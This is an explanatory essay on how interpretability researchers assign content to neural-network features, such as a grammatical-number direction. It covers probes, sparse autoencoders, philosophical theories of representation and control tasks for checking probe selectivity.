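# Assigning content to the internal features of neural networks, and testing the assignment

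## Features, directions and the claims made about them

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Given "The keys next to the counter", a good model puts more probability on "are" than on "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. This behavior comes from training, which adjusted the network's numerical weights to improve its predictions, and not from a grammar rule that a programmer wrote. Anything the model does with the plural of "keys" is done by arithmetic on long lists of numbers.

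Interpretability researchers study that arithmetic. Many of their findings assign a content to something inside the network, such as that one neuron detects curves, that one direction represents the truth of a statement, or that another represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. (In machine learning, "feature attribution" usually means scoring which parts of an input mattered to an output, which is a different task.) People use such findings to monitor models and change their behaviour, and if a direction is mislabelled, a monitor built on it tracks the wrong thing.

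### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for every position in the text. In Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers, the list has 512 entries. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traced subject-verb agreement through that model from the noun to the verb. The vector at "keys" differs from the vector at "counter", and the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, so information about "keys" has to reach that position. Attention, the part of each layer that copies information between positions, carries it there.

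Researchers call a single entry of the vector a neuron. A direction is more general. It is a line through the space of possible activation vectors, and one can write it as a list of numbers $w$ of the same length as the activation vector $h$. To find how far $h$ extends along $w$, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add:

$$w \cdot h = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots$$

When $w$ has length 1, this number is the projection of $h$ onto $w$. With $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, it is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A neuron is the special case in which $w$ has a single 1 and 0 everywhere else. A direction that gives high numbers for "keys", "dogs" and "children" and low ones for "key", "dog" and "child" is a candidate for representing plurality.

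Single neurons would be easier to study, but they often respond to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from earlier work in which one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than its vectors have dimensions. In the standard model, $h$ is a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. A space of 512 dimensions fits at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. With more properties than that, some directions overlap, and reading along one picks up a little of the others ("cross-talk").

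*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy case to show why a network might represent more properties than it has numbers to store them in. Two properties share a single number, with 1 added when the first is present and 1 subtracted when the second is. The number is ambiguous only when both are present, because it is then 0, as it is when neither is. If each property occurs independently in one input in a hundred, both occur together in one in ten thousand.

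A neuron can also have mixed responses without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two properties stored along perpendicular directions that sit at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both properties, although nothing overlaps and no information is lost. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Either way, the unit worth interpreting may be a direction that no single neuron lines up with.

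### Two meanings of "feature"

The usual word for that unit is "feature", which is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for an internal component, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The vehicle does the representing and enters into the network's computation, and the content is the condition it represents.

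Recent surveys still disagree about what a feature is. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space, which is a vehicle of representation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the word for a concept or relation in an input, which is the content represented. The appendix to *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that there is no consensus definition.

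The distinction matters because vehicles and contents don't come in matched pairs. Solinsky and Pakhomov found several vehicles in Pythia-70m that one might label "plural noun". One responded mostly to plurals for people ("farmers", "villagers"), another to many concrete objects ("lamps", "buckets"), and a third to a strange mixture of art, learning and religion ("novels", "saints"). Which contents the model represents is therefore a separate question from which vehicles carry them. "The model has a plural feature" sounds like an answer to both, but the model could represent plurality without any single vehicle carrying that content.

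### Where candidates come from

A researcher who starts with a content, such as grammatical number, can train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from activation vectors. The researcher collects vectors from sentences with singular and plural subjects, labels them and fits a linear classifier, whose weights form a direction. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) does this for BERT, an older language model that fills in masked words. Hao and Linzen then erased that direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this to get up to eight directions. High accuracy alone is weak evidence about the network, because a probe can also learn arbitrary labels. Researchers therefore also look at selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a task with random labels.

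The difference of class means can be computed without training, by subtracting the average activation vector for singular subjects from the average for plural subjects. The resulting direction also reflects anything else that differs on average between the two sets of sentences. If the plural sentences mention people more often, part of the "plural" direction is about people.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without any content. It learns a large stock of directions $v_i$ and rewrites each activation vector as

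$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, v_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and nearly all the strengths $f_i(h)$ are zero. One type that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained keeps only the 32 strongest. The training objective contains no labels, so someone, or another model, has to look at the texts on which a direction is active and give it a name afterwards.

A search by intervention starts from behaviour. The researcher runs the model on "The keys next to the counter" and on "The key next to the counter", copies one component's value from the second run into the first, and records how far the preference for "are" drops. Because a separate run for every component takes a lot of compute, Brinkmann and colleagues estimate the effect by multiplying the change in the component by the slope of the output with respect to it. This estimate can miss relevant features. On one set of sentences, Solinsky and Pakhomov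 used it and found only one of three plural features, although all three affected the verb when changed by realistic amounts. Even a perfect search would identify only the vehicles that matter to the verb, and their contents would still have to be determined.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of these methods presuppose that directions are the right sort of vehicle. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that they are: networks encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces. Shi and colleagues write it as

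$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which property $j$ is present in the text $x$ and $w_j$ is its direction. On this picture the vector at "keys" is roughly a plural direction plus a noun direction plus a good many others.

The strong version is that every feature the network uses is linear. It has clear counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list transformers that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a recurrent network that encodes token position in concentric layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version is only that some features are linear, and many cases support it, including plurality in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B. But Lee and colleagues reasonably object that the weak version is very hard to refute,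 since no failure counts against it.

A third version divides the claim by what one can do with the direction. The three parts are that all pairs differing only in the concept (such as "key" and "keys") share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. A proof shows that these coincide under a suitable inner product, but it covers only the last layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

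Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a given model, place in the model, definition of the content and dataset. Their best example is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" reached 99 per cent. The place in the model matters as much. Hao and Linzen found that changing activations in BERT's last three layers along grammatical number directions learned at the subject had no effect on the verb. When they instead learned the directions at the verb's position and intervened on the last layer, the share of correct verbs fell to 7.6 per cent.

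### Six levels of claim

"The model represents the number of the subject" can thus mean several things. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels.

| Level | What the claim says | The case of "keys" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the property better from $h$ than without it | The vector at "counter" helps in guessing the subject's number |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the value to a stated accuracy | A linear probe nearly always gets the number right |
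| 3. Identification | The analysis recovers the direction itself, up to order, sign and scale | The direction found is the one along which the network stores plurality |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing $h$ by its reconstruction preserves later behaviour | With an SAE's version of the vector in place, the model still prefers "are" |
| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature moves behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing plurality at "keys" produces "is", by way of the subject's number |
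| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts internal and behavioural counterfactuals that nobody fitted it to | The account predicts the verb, and the later activations, under new interventions |

Shi and colleagues say explicitly that the levels do not form a chain of implications, and each step up can fail.

In the example of two properties stored in one number, every linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each property unexplained, however rare the properties are, while a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly. A linear probe would therefore understate how well the number encodes them.

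Knowing that a property is accessible does not identify the direction that stores it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the vectors that write properties into a layer from the vectors that read them out. Suppose a network stores plurality along (1, 0) and "concerns people" along (0.6, 0.8). The reading vector (1, −0.75) recovers plurality perfectly, because its product with the first direction is 1 and with the second is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But it is not the plural direction, and adding it to the activations to make the model "more plural" would raise plurality by about 1.56 and also lower "concerns people" by about 0.94.

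Finding the right direction for one property also does not give a working substitute for the whole vector. Solinsky and Pakhomov's SAEs accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the variance in nearly all the components they studied, but the verb may still depend on the remaining variance.

A substitute that works can also include parts that have no effect. Some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m have no effect on the verb when altered. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) report the same gap in small networks trained to close nested brackets. A probe recovered the depth of nesting moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy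 on distant pairs by almost 97 percentage points. Their follow-up tests suggest that the probe's directions help compute where attention goes, so calling them unused would be too strong.

Causal deployment is easy to overclaim because it requires the feature to act "through the claimed pathway". Solinsky and Pakhomov found an SAE feature in the fifth layer, 4:mlp:961, that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they set it by hand. It seemed to carry the number of a distant subject to the verb. They then checked its ordinary values in sentences such as "The man that the dog sees", where the upcoming verb has to agree with "man". The feature followed the number of the embedded noun, "dog", and the model did not use it for the long-distance agreement, so the obvious label was wrong even though the intervention had changed the model's behaviour.

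A feature may do its expected job without supporting the expected account of the mechanism. In Pythia-70m's embedding layer, the strongest feature for number was tested on sentences with a relative clause. Giving the feature its singular value on a plural noun closed 64 per cent of the gap between plural and singular verb preferences, while giving it its plural value on a singular noun closed only 21 per cent. If number worked as a two-way switch, the two swaps should have been about equally effective. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Their main feature in Llama-3.1-8b showed the opposite asymmetry on the same test (46 against 69 per cent), so the size of the asymmetry does not carry over from model to model.

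Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make similar but coarser distinctions in *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability. If a probe predicts from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, that justifies saying that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model represents refusal there. If an intervention changes the refusal rate, that shows an effect only under the tested conditions, and other mechanisms may exist.

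### Too many contents for one direction

Suppose a direction gives a high projection on "The keys next to the counter" and a low one on "The key next to the counter". The first sentence has a plural subject and a plural first noun, its second word ends in "s", it mentions more than one object of the same kind, and "are" is a likely next word. Any of these could be the direction's content, and all of them fit this pair of sentences equally well.

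Better test sentences rule out some rival interpretations of a feature. The singular noun "counter" already rules out "the nearest noun is plural". "The children next to the counter" separates plurality from the final "s", and "Next to the counter, the keys" separates the subject from the first noun. But "the next verb is likely to be plural" coincides with "the subject is plural" wherever the model gets its grammar right, and no list of sentences can cover every property that nobody has thought of. Some properties are also hard to separate because the language marks them together. Brinkmann and colleagues found that singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6 per cent of their features across languages, which they attributed to words like the French "il" that mark both.

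A direction that correlates with one property will also correlate, to some degree, with everything that goes along with that property in the data. Almost any attribution, right or wrong, can therefore start from a good correlation. An attribution is credible only if it passes a test that its rivals would fail.

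## What fixes the content of an internal state

Suppose a direction in a language model gives a high projection for every plural subject and for a few singular subjects that look plural, such as "news", "physics" and "lens". One researcher labels it "plural" and counts "news" as an error. Another labels it "plural or looks plural" and counts no errors. Both labels fit the same measurements, so to choose between them, the researchers need an account of what gives a state one content rather than another.

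Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what fixes the content of an internal state, and interpretability researchers borrow from most of them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) review the main ones in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and argue that language models meet the conditions of each.

### Carrying information

On informational theories, a state represents something at least partly by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske's definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein report it, is strict: a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Other definitions require only that the state raise the probability of p, or that it reduce uncertainty (entropy).

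In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sentences, 500 have plural subjects and 10 have singular subjects that look plural, such as "news". The direction is high for exactly these 510 sentences, so the subject is plural in 98 per cent of the cases where it is high. By Dretske's definition, the direction therefore carries the information that the subject is plural or looks plural, which is true in all 510 cases, but not the information that the subject is plural. The entropy measure also ranks the longer label higher, at about 1.00 bits compared with 0.93 for plurality.

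The disjunction problem is that we can add anything a state responds to by mistake to its content with an "or", and the response then no longer counts as a mistake. Judged by information alone, the longer label is better because it fits the state's responses more closely.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and describes a related gap. A person who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where things are, but its states carry exactly as much information as before. One could do the same to a language model by reversing the sign of the number direction on every sentence. A newly trained probe would read off the number as well as before, but the later layers, which were trained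 with the old sign, would tend to produce "the keys is". The purely informational notion of representation lets computer scientists study the mathematical properties of activations without first settling what a representation is, and Baker and colleagues don't conclude that it is a mistake. But it doesn't explain how a state can be in error, and it doesn't give each state a single content. On this notion, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture all at once.

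Dretske allowed for error by counting only the information that a state carries at the end of a learning period, so that later misfires are mistakes. This helps little with a language model whose training text was full of the word "news". If the direction still responds to "news" when training ends, its content is already disjunctive, with "news" as one of the alternatives, and the response is not an error.

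Jerry Fodor proposed instead that a concept's content is whatever its other triggers depend on. Cleverly painted mules sometimes trigger the concept ZEBRA, but only because zebras do, and not the other way round, so the content is "zebra". The content of the number direction therefore depends on how the network computes it. If the network stores a number for each noun, and "news" ended up among the plurals because it resembles them, then the response to "news" depends on the response to plurals, and the content is "plural". But if the direction mostly picks up a final "s", then "keys" and "news" trigger it in the same way and neither response depends on the other. No correlation between the direction and the grammar of the subject can distinguish these two cases.

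### Selection and learning

Teleological theories explain content partly by history. For Ruth Millikan, a state's content depends on the function of the system that produces it. On the standard view, a system's function is whatever explains why natural selection kept the system. In Nicholas Shea's broader version, internal states represent when they stand in exploitable relations to the world (such as correlation) and interact in internal processes, and when both the relations and the processes serve some task or function. Learning, like natural selection, can stabilise such an arrangement.

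Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model's training history can take the place of the evolutionary history it lacks, because training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. Unlike mutations, training updates aren't random, but evolution and training both make some outcomes count as successes and others as failures, which seems to be what the theory needs.

The first researcher can use this to reply that training kept the number direction because it made "are" more probable after "the keys", where "are" was usually correct. After "the news", the direction made the prediction worse, and training acted to reduce that response. So the direction's function is to mark plurals, and its response to "news" is a malfunction.

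The reply is good, but it depends on how one describes the function. Karen Neander's standard example is a perceptual state in toads that responds to small, dark, moving things. The state helped toads catch flies, but Neander says it represents small, dark, moving things, and on that view a toad that snaps at a moving pellet hasn't misperceived anything. By the same reasoning, the direction might represent a plural-looking form, with real plurals only the reason the form was useful. The training history is also compatible with the content "a plural verb is coming". Prediction error depends only on the next word, so training rewarded that content exactly as much as "the subject is plural" wherever the two go together.

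### Causal role

On role theories, which go back to philosophers such as Robert Cummins and Ned Block, a state has its content because of its place among the causes and effects in a system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through an example. A child sees two shapes and then two faces, and has to say whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. A simple algorithm for this has three steps:

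1. Set $B_1$ to 1 if the shapes are the same, and otherwise to 0.
2. Set $B_2$ to 1 if the faces have the same expression, and otherwise to 0.
3. Answer "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

If we assume the meanings of the inputs and the answer, $B_2$'s place in the algorithm is enough to give it the content "the faces have the same expression". $B_2$ can also be wrong. If we set it to 0 while both faces are smiling, the answer will be wrong too. Part of a neural network inherits this content if it corresponds to $B_2$ under causal abstraction, which means roughly that matching interventions have the same effects in the algorithm and the network.

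Solinsky and Pakhomov take a similar view, which they call behaviourist, in their work on grammatical number. They hold that a feature gets its meaning from the causal chains that run through it from the prompt to the next word. They tie the prompt end of these chains to the ordinary meanings of English words. They also point out that a model could turn gibberish into gibberish through the same kind of chains, so the human-readable part of the content comes from people being able to read the model's input and output.

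The disjunction problem recurs here in a new form. Suppose a network solves the shapes-and-faces task except that it treats one particular pair of different faces as the same. The network seems to misrepresent that pair, but a second algorithm, whose $B_2$ has the exception built in, fits the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can misrepresent only if we may sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits it less well. They suggest that we might do so because the simpler algorithm may predict better in new cases, or because the larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it. Training does correct a language model's wrong verbs, but once the weights stop changing, the preference has to rest mainly on simplicity.

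### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into experiments. The starting point is a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. A set of activations represents a property, relative to that task, if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** The activations bear information about the property.
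- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property on some input.

Harding calls these building blocks for a theory of representation, and not strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

Researchers test the information criterion by training a probe on activations and evaluating it on sentences it wasn't trained on. The criterion applies to the whole set of activations, because a single vector is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. The direction for grammatical number easily meets this criterion with the label "plural", and also with the longer label "plural or looks plural".

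To test whether a model uses information about number, the experimenter has to reduce that information, leave other information roughly as it was, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the intervention changes this to 50 per cent each, that is evidence that the model was using number. If it changes the prediction to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", the model may now be doing badly at its task, but its output still reflects that the subject is singular. Other information has to be left alone because an intervention might also garble, say, the model's analysis of which words depend on which, and the verb prediction would then get worse for a different reason.

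Experiments on subject number meet this standard fairly well. Hao and Linzen found that changing BERT's linear encoding of subject number predictably affects whether its verbs are correct. The encoding starts at the subject and has moved to the verb's position by the final layer, so the place of the intervention matters. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports an axis for grammatical number in models from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). Reflecting a model's state across the plane perpendicular to this axis makes the model write sentences with inverted agreement, with little disruption to other words. This is the expected kind of damage, but the procedure skips any position where a singular or plural verb is unlikely, so some of the intervention's precision comes from the design.

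Testing for misrepresentation requires the opposite experiment, in which the experimenter takes an input on which the system fails, moves the activations toward the true value of the property and checks whether the output improves. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already done something close to this with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained classifiers to predict the number of the main verb from the network's state. On the second layer's memory, the classifiers were right 91 per cent of the time for sentences where the network preferred the correct verb, but only 65 per cent where it preferred the wrong one. The problem already appeared at the subject, so they paused the network just after it, adjusted the network's state until the classifier's prediction was slightly closer to the truth,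 and let the network continue reading.

Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on grammatical nonsense. Before the nudge, the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" as the next word in "An official estimate issued in 2003". Afterwards it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability. The network's predictions for ordinary text hardly changed, so the nudge seems to have done little damage.

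This is decent evidence that the network sometimes had the grammatical number wrong, but the nudge removed only about a third of the errors on ordinary sentences. The nudge also supplied the right answer, which would help a network that had no information about number as well as one that had it backwards, and only the second case is misrepresentation. One result favours misrepresentation. In the sentences the network got wrong, the classifiers did worse than chance after a distracting noun of the other number, whereas a state with no information would give results around chance.

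By these criteria, the label "plural" explains the network's error on "news" better than "plural or looks plural" does. Moving the state toward "singular" on "The news from the front" should make "is" more likely and so improve the output. On the label "plural", the state was wrong, which explains the bad verb. On the longer label, the state was right and the rest of the network responded to it as usual, so the bad verb is left unexplained. The shorter label is the better explanation only because the task includes a standard, English grammar, by which "the news are" is a bad output. Harding grants that some cases have no answer. If two properties go together so closely in the training data that no intervention can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

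### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts most of this but rejects the misrepresentation criterion and the relativity to a task. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

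Yetman's argument about tasks uses a map of Toronto. The map explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two points in the city. If we say only that it represents the streets relative to the first trip, we leave out its use for all the other trips, which is most of the reason to call it a map.

Yetman uses the same map to argue against the misrepresentation criterion. Philosophers like Shea hold that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. But someone who lines up the compass rose backwards will reliably get lost with a perfect map, and someone who drives only on highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing without the algorithm that uses them, and so sees no need to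 put misrepresentation on the list.

Under Harding's test, a state misrepresents a property if and only if correcting it improves the output. The highway example is a problem for this test because the side streets on the map are wrong, yet correcting them doesn't help a driver who stays on the highway. The same problem arises in language models. The verb in "The news arrived" has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so if a model represents the wrong number at "news", correcting it doesn't improve the output. The test has to use sentences where number matters, as Harding recommends.

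But the example of a map with the wrong side streets doesn't count against the criterion itself, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The map does misrepresent, and Yetman's argument depends on its doing so. Yetman also objects that knowledge is a representational state that can't misrepresent, since nobody can know a falsehood. This objection seems weak, because the state inside a person that amounts to knowledge could have existed and been false.

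Dropping the criterion also has a drawback, which the word "news" illustrates because it looks plural but is singular. The direction carries information about both plurality and looking plural, the model can exploit both, and its choice of verbs is robustly related to both. By Yetman's four conditions, the direction seems to represent both. This doesn't contradict Yetman's position, which is explicitly neutral about what language models represent, but the conditions don't tell a researcher which label to use.

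Yetman's point about tasks is stronger. If a direction affects the choice between "is" and "are" but not between "itself" and "themselves", "plural" is too broad a label for it. The sensible fix is to widen the task. A researcher could find the direction with verbs and then test it on pronouns, or on Goldstein and Levinstein's example, "I ate these", where changing the represented number of "these" from plural to singular should favour "apple" over "apples". But the researcher can't drop the task altogether, because without one, nothing makes "the news are" a mistake. Harding also has a practical reason for stipulating the task. A modern model is pretrained, then tuned on other objectives, and can pick up new tasks from its prompt, so its history doesn't identify one task as the real one.

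Some contents require extra conditions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for deciding when a direction shows what a model believes: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information condition, and use is close to Harding's condition of the same name. Coherence means that the beliefs fit together logically, so that a model doesn't rate both a sentence and its negation as likely. Uniformity means that the same direction works across subject matters. By these standards, a direction that sorts true from false statements about cities but fails on chemistry should not be labelled "the model believes this", however well it does on cities. Herrmann and Levinstein say that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties in general, although Yetman's requirement that a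 representation work across tasks looks a lot like uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein also consider the misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes.

Baker and colleagues explain some of these disagreements by distinguishing four senses of "use". A state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages can use, and later stages may actually use it. The signals leaving the retina carry useful information about an object's identity, but not in a form that a simple decoder can read. A rat solving a maze may encode the texture of the walls in a readable form without needing it. People who say that a linear probe shows what a layer "represents" usually mean that the information is in a usable format, whereas Harding and Yetman mean that later stages actually use it.

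### Relational structure

The accounts so far base content on what a state responds to or what it does. Structural theories base it on how states relate to one another, as the distances between marks on a map mirror those between towns. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested whether such relations are enough to tell what a neuron stands for.

The networks were small classifiers of handwritten digits, with 784 input neurons (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and ten output neurons (one per digit). Lässig trained 1,000 of them in the standard way and 1,000 with dropout, which switches off a random 20 per cent of the hidden neurons at each training step, and left another 1,000 untrained. The task was to work out which digit each output neuron stood for, using only the network's weights, after the output neurons had been shuffled.

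Each output neuron has 50 incoming weights. Lässig computed how similar these were for every pair of output neurons, which gives a 10-by-10 table, and averaged the tables of five networks in which each neuron's digit was known. For each test network, a program then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten neurons and kept the one whose table was closest to the average. This identified the digits with 100 per cent accuracy in networks trained with dropout, 38 per cent in those with standard training and 12 per cent in untrained ones, where guessing gives 10 per cent. A decoder trained on many networks was less accurate, at 75, 25 and 10 per cent. It did much worse when it was given only the similarities between the neuron in question and the others, so it also needed the similarities among the other neurons. The method also worked fairly well across networks with different hidden layers.

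One objection is that the known digits in the reference networks are an external key, like the file format that turns a string of bits into a picture. Lässig replies that the decoder discovers a structure already in the networks and doesn't impose one. That is true of the structure, but the method finds the neuron that occupies the same place as the "3" neuron in the reference networks, and we know that the reference neuron means "3" because it responds to threes. Goldstein and Levinstein argue more generally that different sets of things can share the same structure, so structure alone would not determine which set a state is about.

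The gap between 100 and 38 per cent is also a problem for the theory. Both kinds of network classify digits about equally well, and in both it is clear which output neuron means "3". If relations among the weights fixed the content, the standard networks' contents would be rather unclear, and they don't seem to be. Some training methods seem to produce relations that indicate the content without fixing it.

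Structure would be only a weak clue to grammatical number. When Lässig used only two output neurons, accuracy was exactly at chance, because similarity is symmetric and so could not distinguish one neuron from the other. Singular and plural are also just two values, so telling them apart by structure would require their relations to many other things, such as nouns, verbs and pronouns.

### When the label is wrong

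So two people can agree about every experiment on a direction and still disagree about whether its label is correct. Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that a content label doesn't imply a fixed set of abilities, and that whoever uses one should therefore say what it commits them to. The commitments differ as follows for the direction that responds to plurals and to "news".

| Account | "Plural" is the wrong label if... | Verdict in this case |
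|---|---|---|
| Information (Dretske's definition) | the direction is ever high for a singular subject | Wrong |
| Information (raising the probability) | a high value makes a plural subject no more likely | Right, but so is "plural or looks plural" |
| Dependence (Fodor) | lookalikes would trigger it even if plurals didn't | Depends on how the network computes it |
| Selection and learning | training kept it for some other reason | Right, if marking plurals is what made it useful |
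| Causal role | the best algorithm for the network has another variable in its place | Right, if a simpler algorithm can beat one that fits better |
| Harding's criteria | probes fail, verbs don't depend on it, or it could never be wrong | Right, for the task of writing grammatical English |
| Yetman's conditions | it plays no part in robust behaviour related to number | Right, but so is "plural or looks plural" |
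| Relational structure | something else has the place that plurality has in similar networks | Open until one compares it with many other directions |

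## Control tasks and probe selectivity

Under any account of content, the evidence usually starts with a probe. Suppose a probe uses a language model's activation vectors to predict whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and is right 97 per cent of the time. The network may have computed the subject's number and stored it, or the vectors may only preserve which words were in the sentence, and the probe computed the number from those.

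An encoding is lossless if one can recover the whole input from it. A flexible enough probe with enough training data can compute any property that the words of a sentence determine, such as the number of its subject, from any lossless encoding, including the text itself. High accuracy may therefore reflect the probe more than the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had. To find out how much a probe can do by itself, they train it again on a "control task" that has nothing to do with grammar.

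### Building a control task

A control task uses the same sentences as a real task, such as labelling each word with its part of speech, but replaces the labels. A word type is a distinct word, and a token is one occurrence of it.

1. Take the same set of possible labels as in the real task.
2. For each word type, draw one label at random, independently of all the others.
3. Give every token the label of its type, whatever the sentence.

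Consider a language with five words and four parts of speech.

| Word type | Real tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| they | pronoun | noun |
| watch | verb or noun, depending on the sentence | determiner |
| the | determiner | noun |
| keys | noun | verb |
| rust | verb or noun, depending on the sentence | pronoun |

The real tags of "They watch the watch" are pronoun, verb, determiner, noun. The control labels are noun, determiner, noun, determiner. To produce the control labels, a probe has to identify each word from its activation vector and recall the label randomly assigned to it. Neither grammar nor the labels of other words help. A probe that recalls one label per word can be perfect on the control task, but on the real task it gets at least one "watch" wrong because it gives both the same tag.

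There is a ceiling on control accuracy. If a share $s$ of the test tokens belong to types that also occur in the training data, and guessing is right with probability $c$ on the rest, then the best expected accuracy is

$$s + (1 - s)\,c.$$

Suppose we train on "They watch the watch" and test on "The keys rust". Only "the" is familiar, so $s$ is 1/3. With four equally likely labels, $c$ is 1/4, and the ceiling is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. The real task has no such ceiling, because a probe can tag an unfamiliar noun correctly if its vector contains some general sign that the word is a noun.

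If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its selectivity (the gap between the two accuracies) is low, and memorisation could explain most of its success.

### Selective and unselective probes

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an older language model whose two layers each read the sentence in both directions. Their sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists have annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags. They drew the control labels in proportion to how often each tag occurs. They used 39,832 sentences to train linear probes and small neural networks on the vectors from ELMo's first layer. The networks' hidden layers had 1,000 units by default.

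| Probe | Setting | Real tags (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 40 per cent dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | 40 per cent dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear | Limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

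With default settings, the network probe beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random labels. Its tiny advantage on real tags could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. The linear probe also learned the random labels well enough to be right on 71 per cent of tokens.

Dropout was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it made the network probe slightly less selective. A likely reason is that dropout works against overfitting, where a model learns quirks of the training sentences that don't recur in the test sentences. Memorising a word's label isn't overfitting in this sense, because the label still applies when the word appears in a test sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore warn that closing the gap between training and test accuracy is not enough to make a probe selective.

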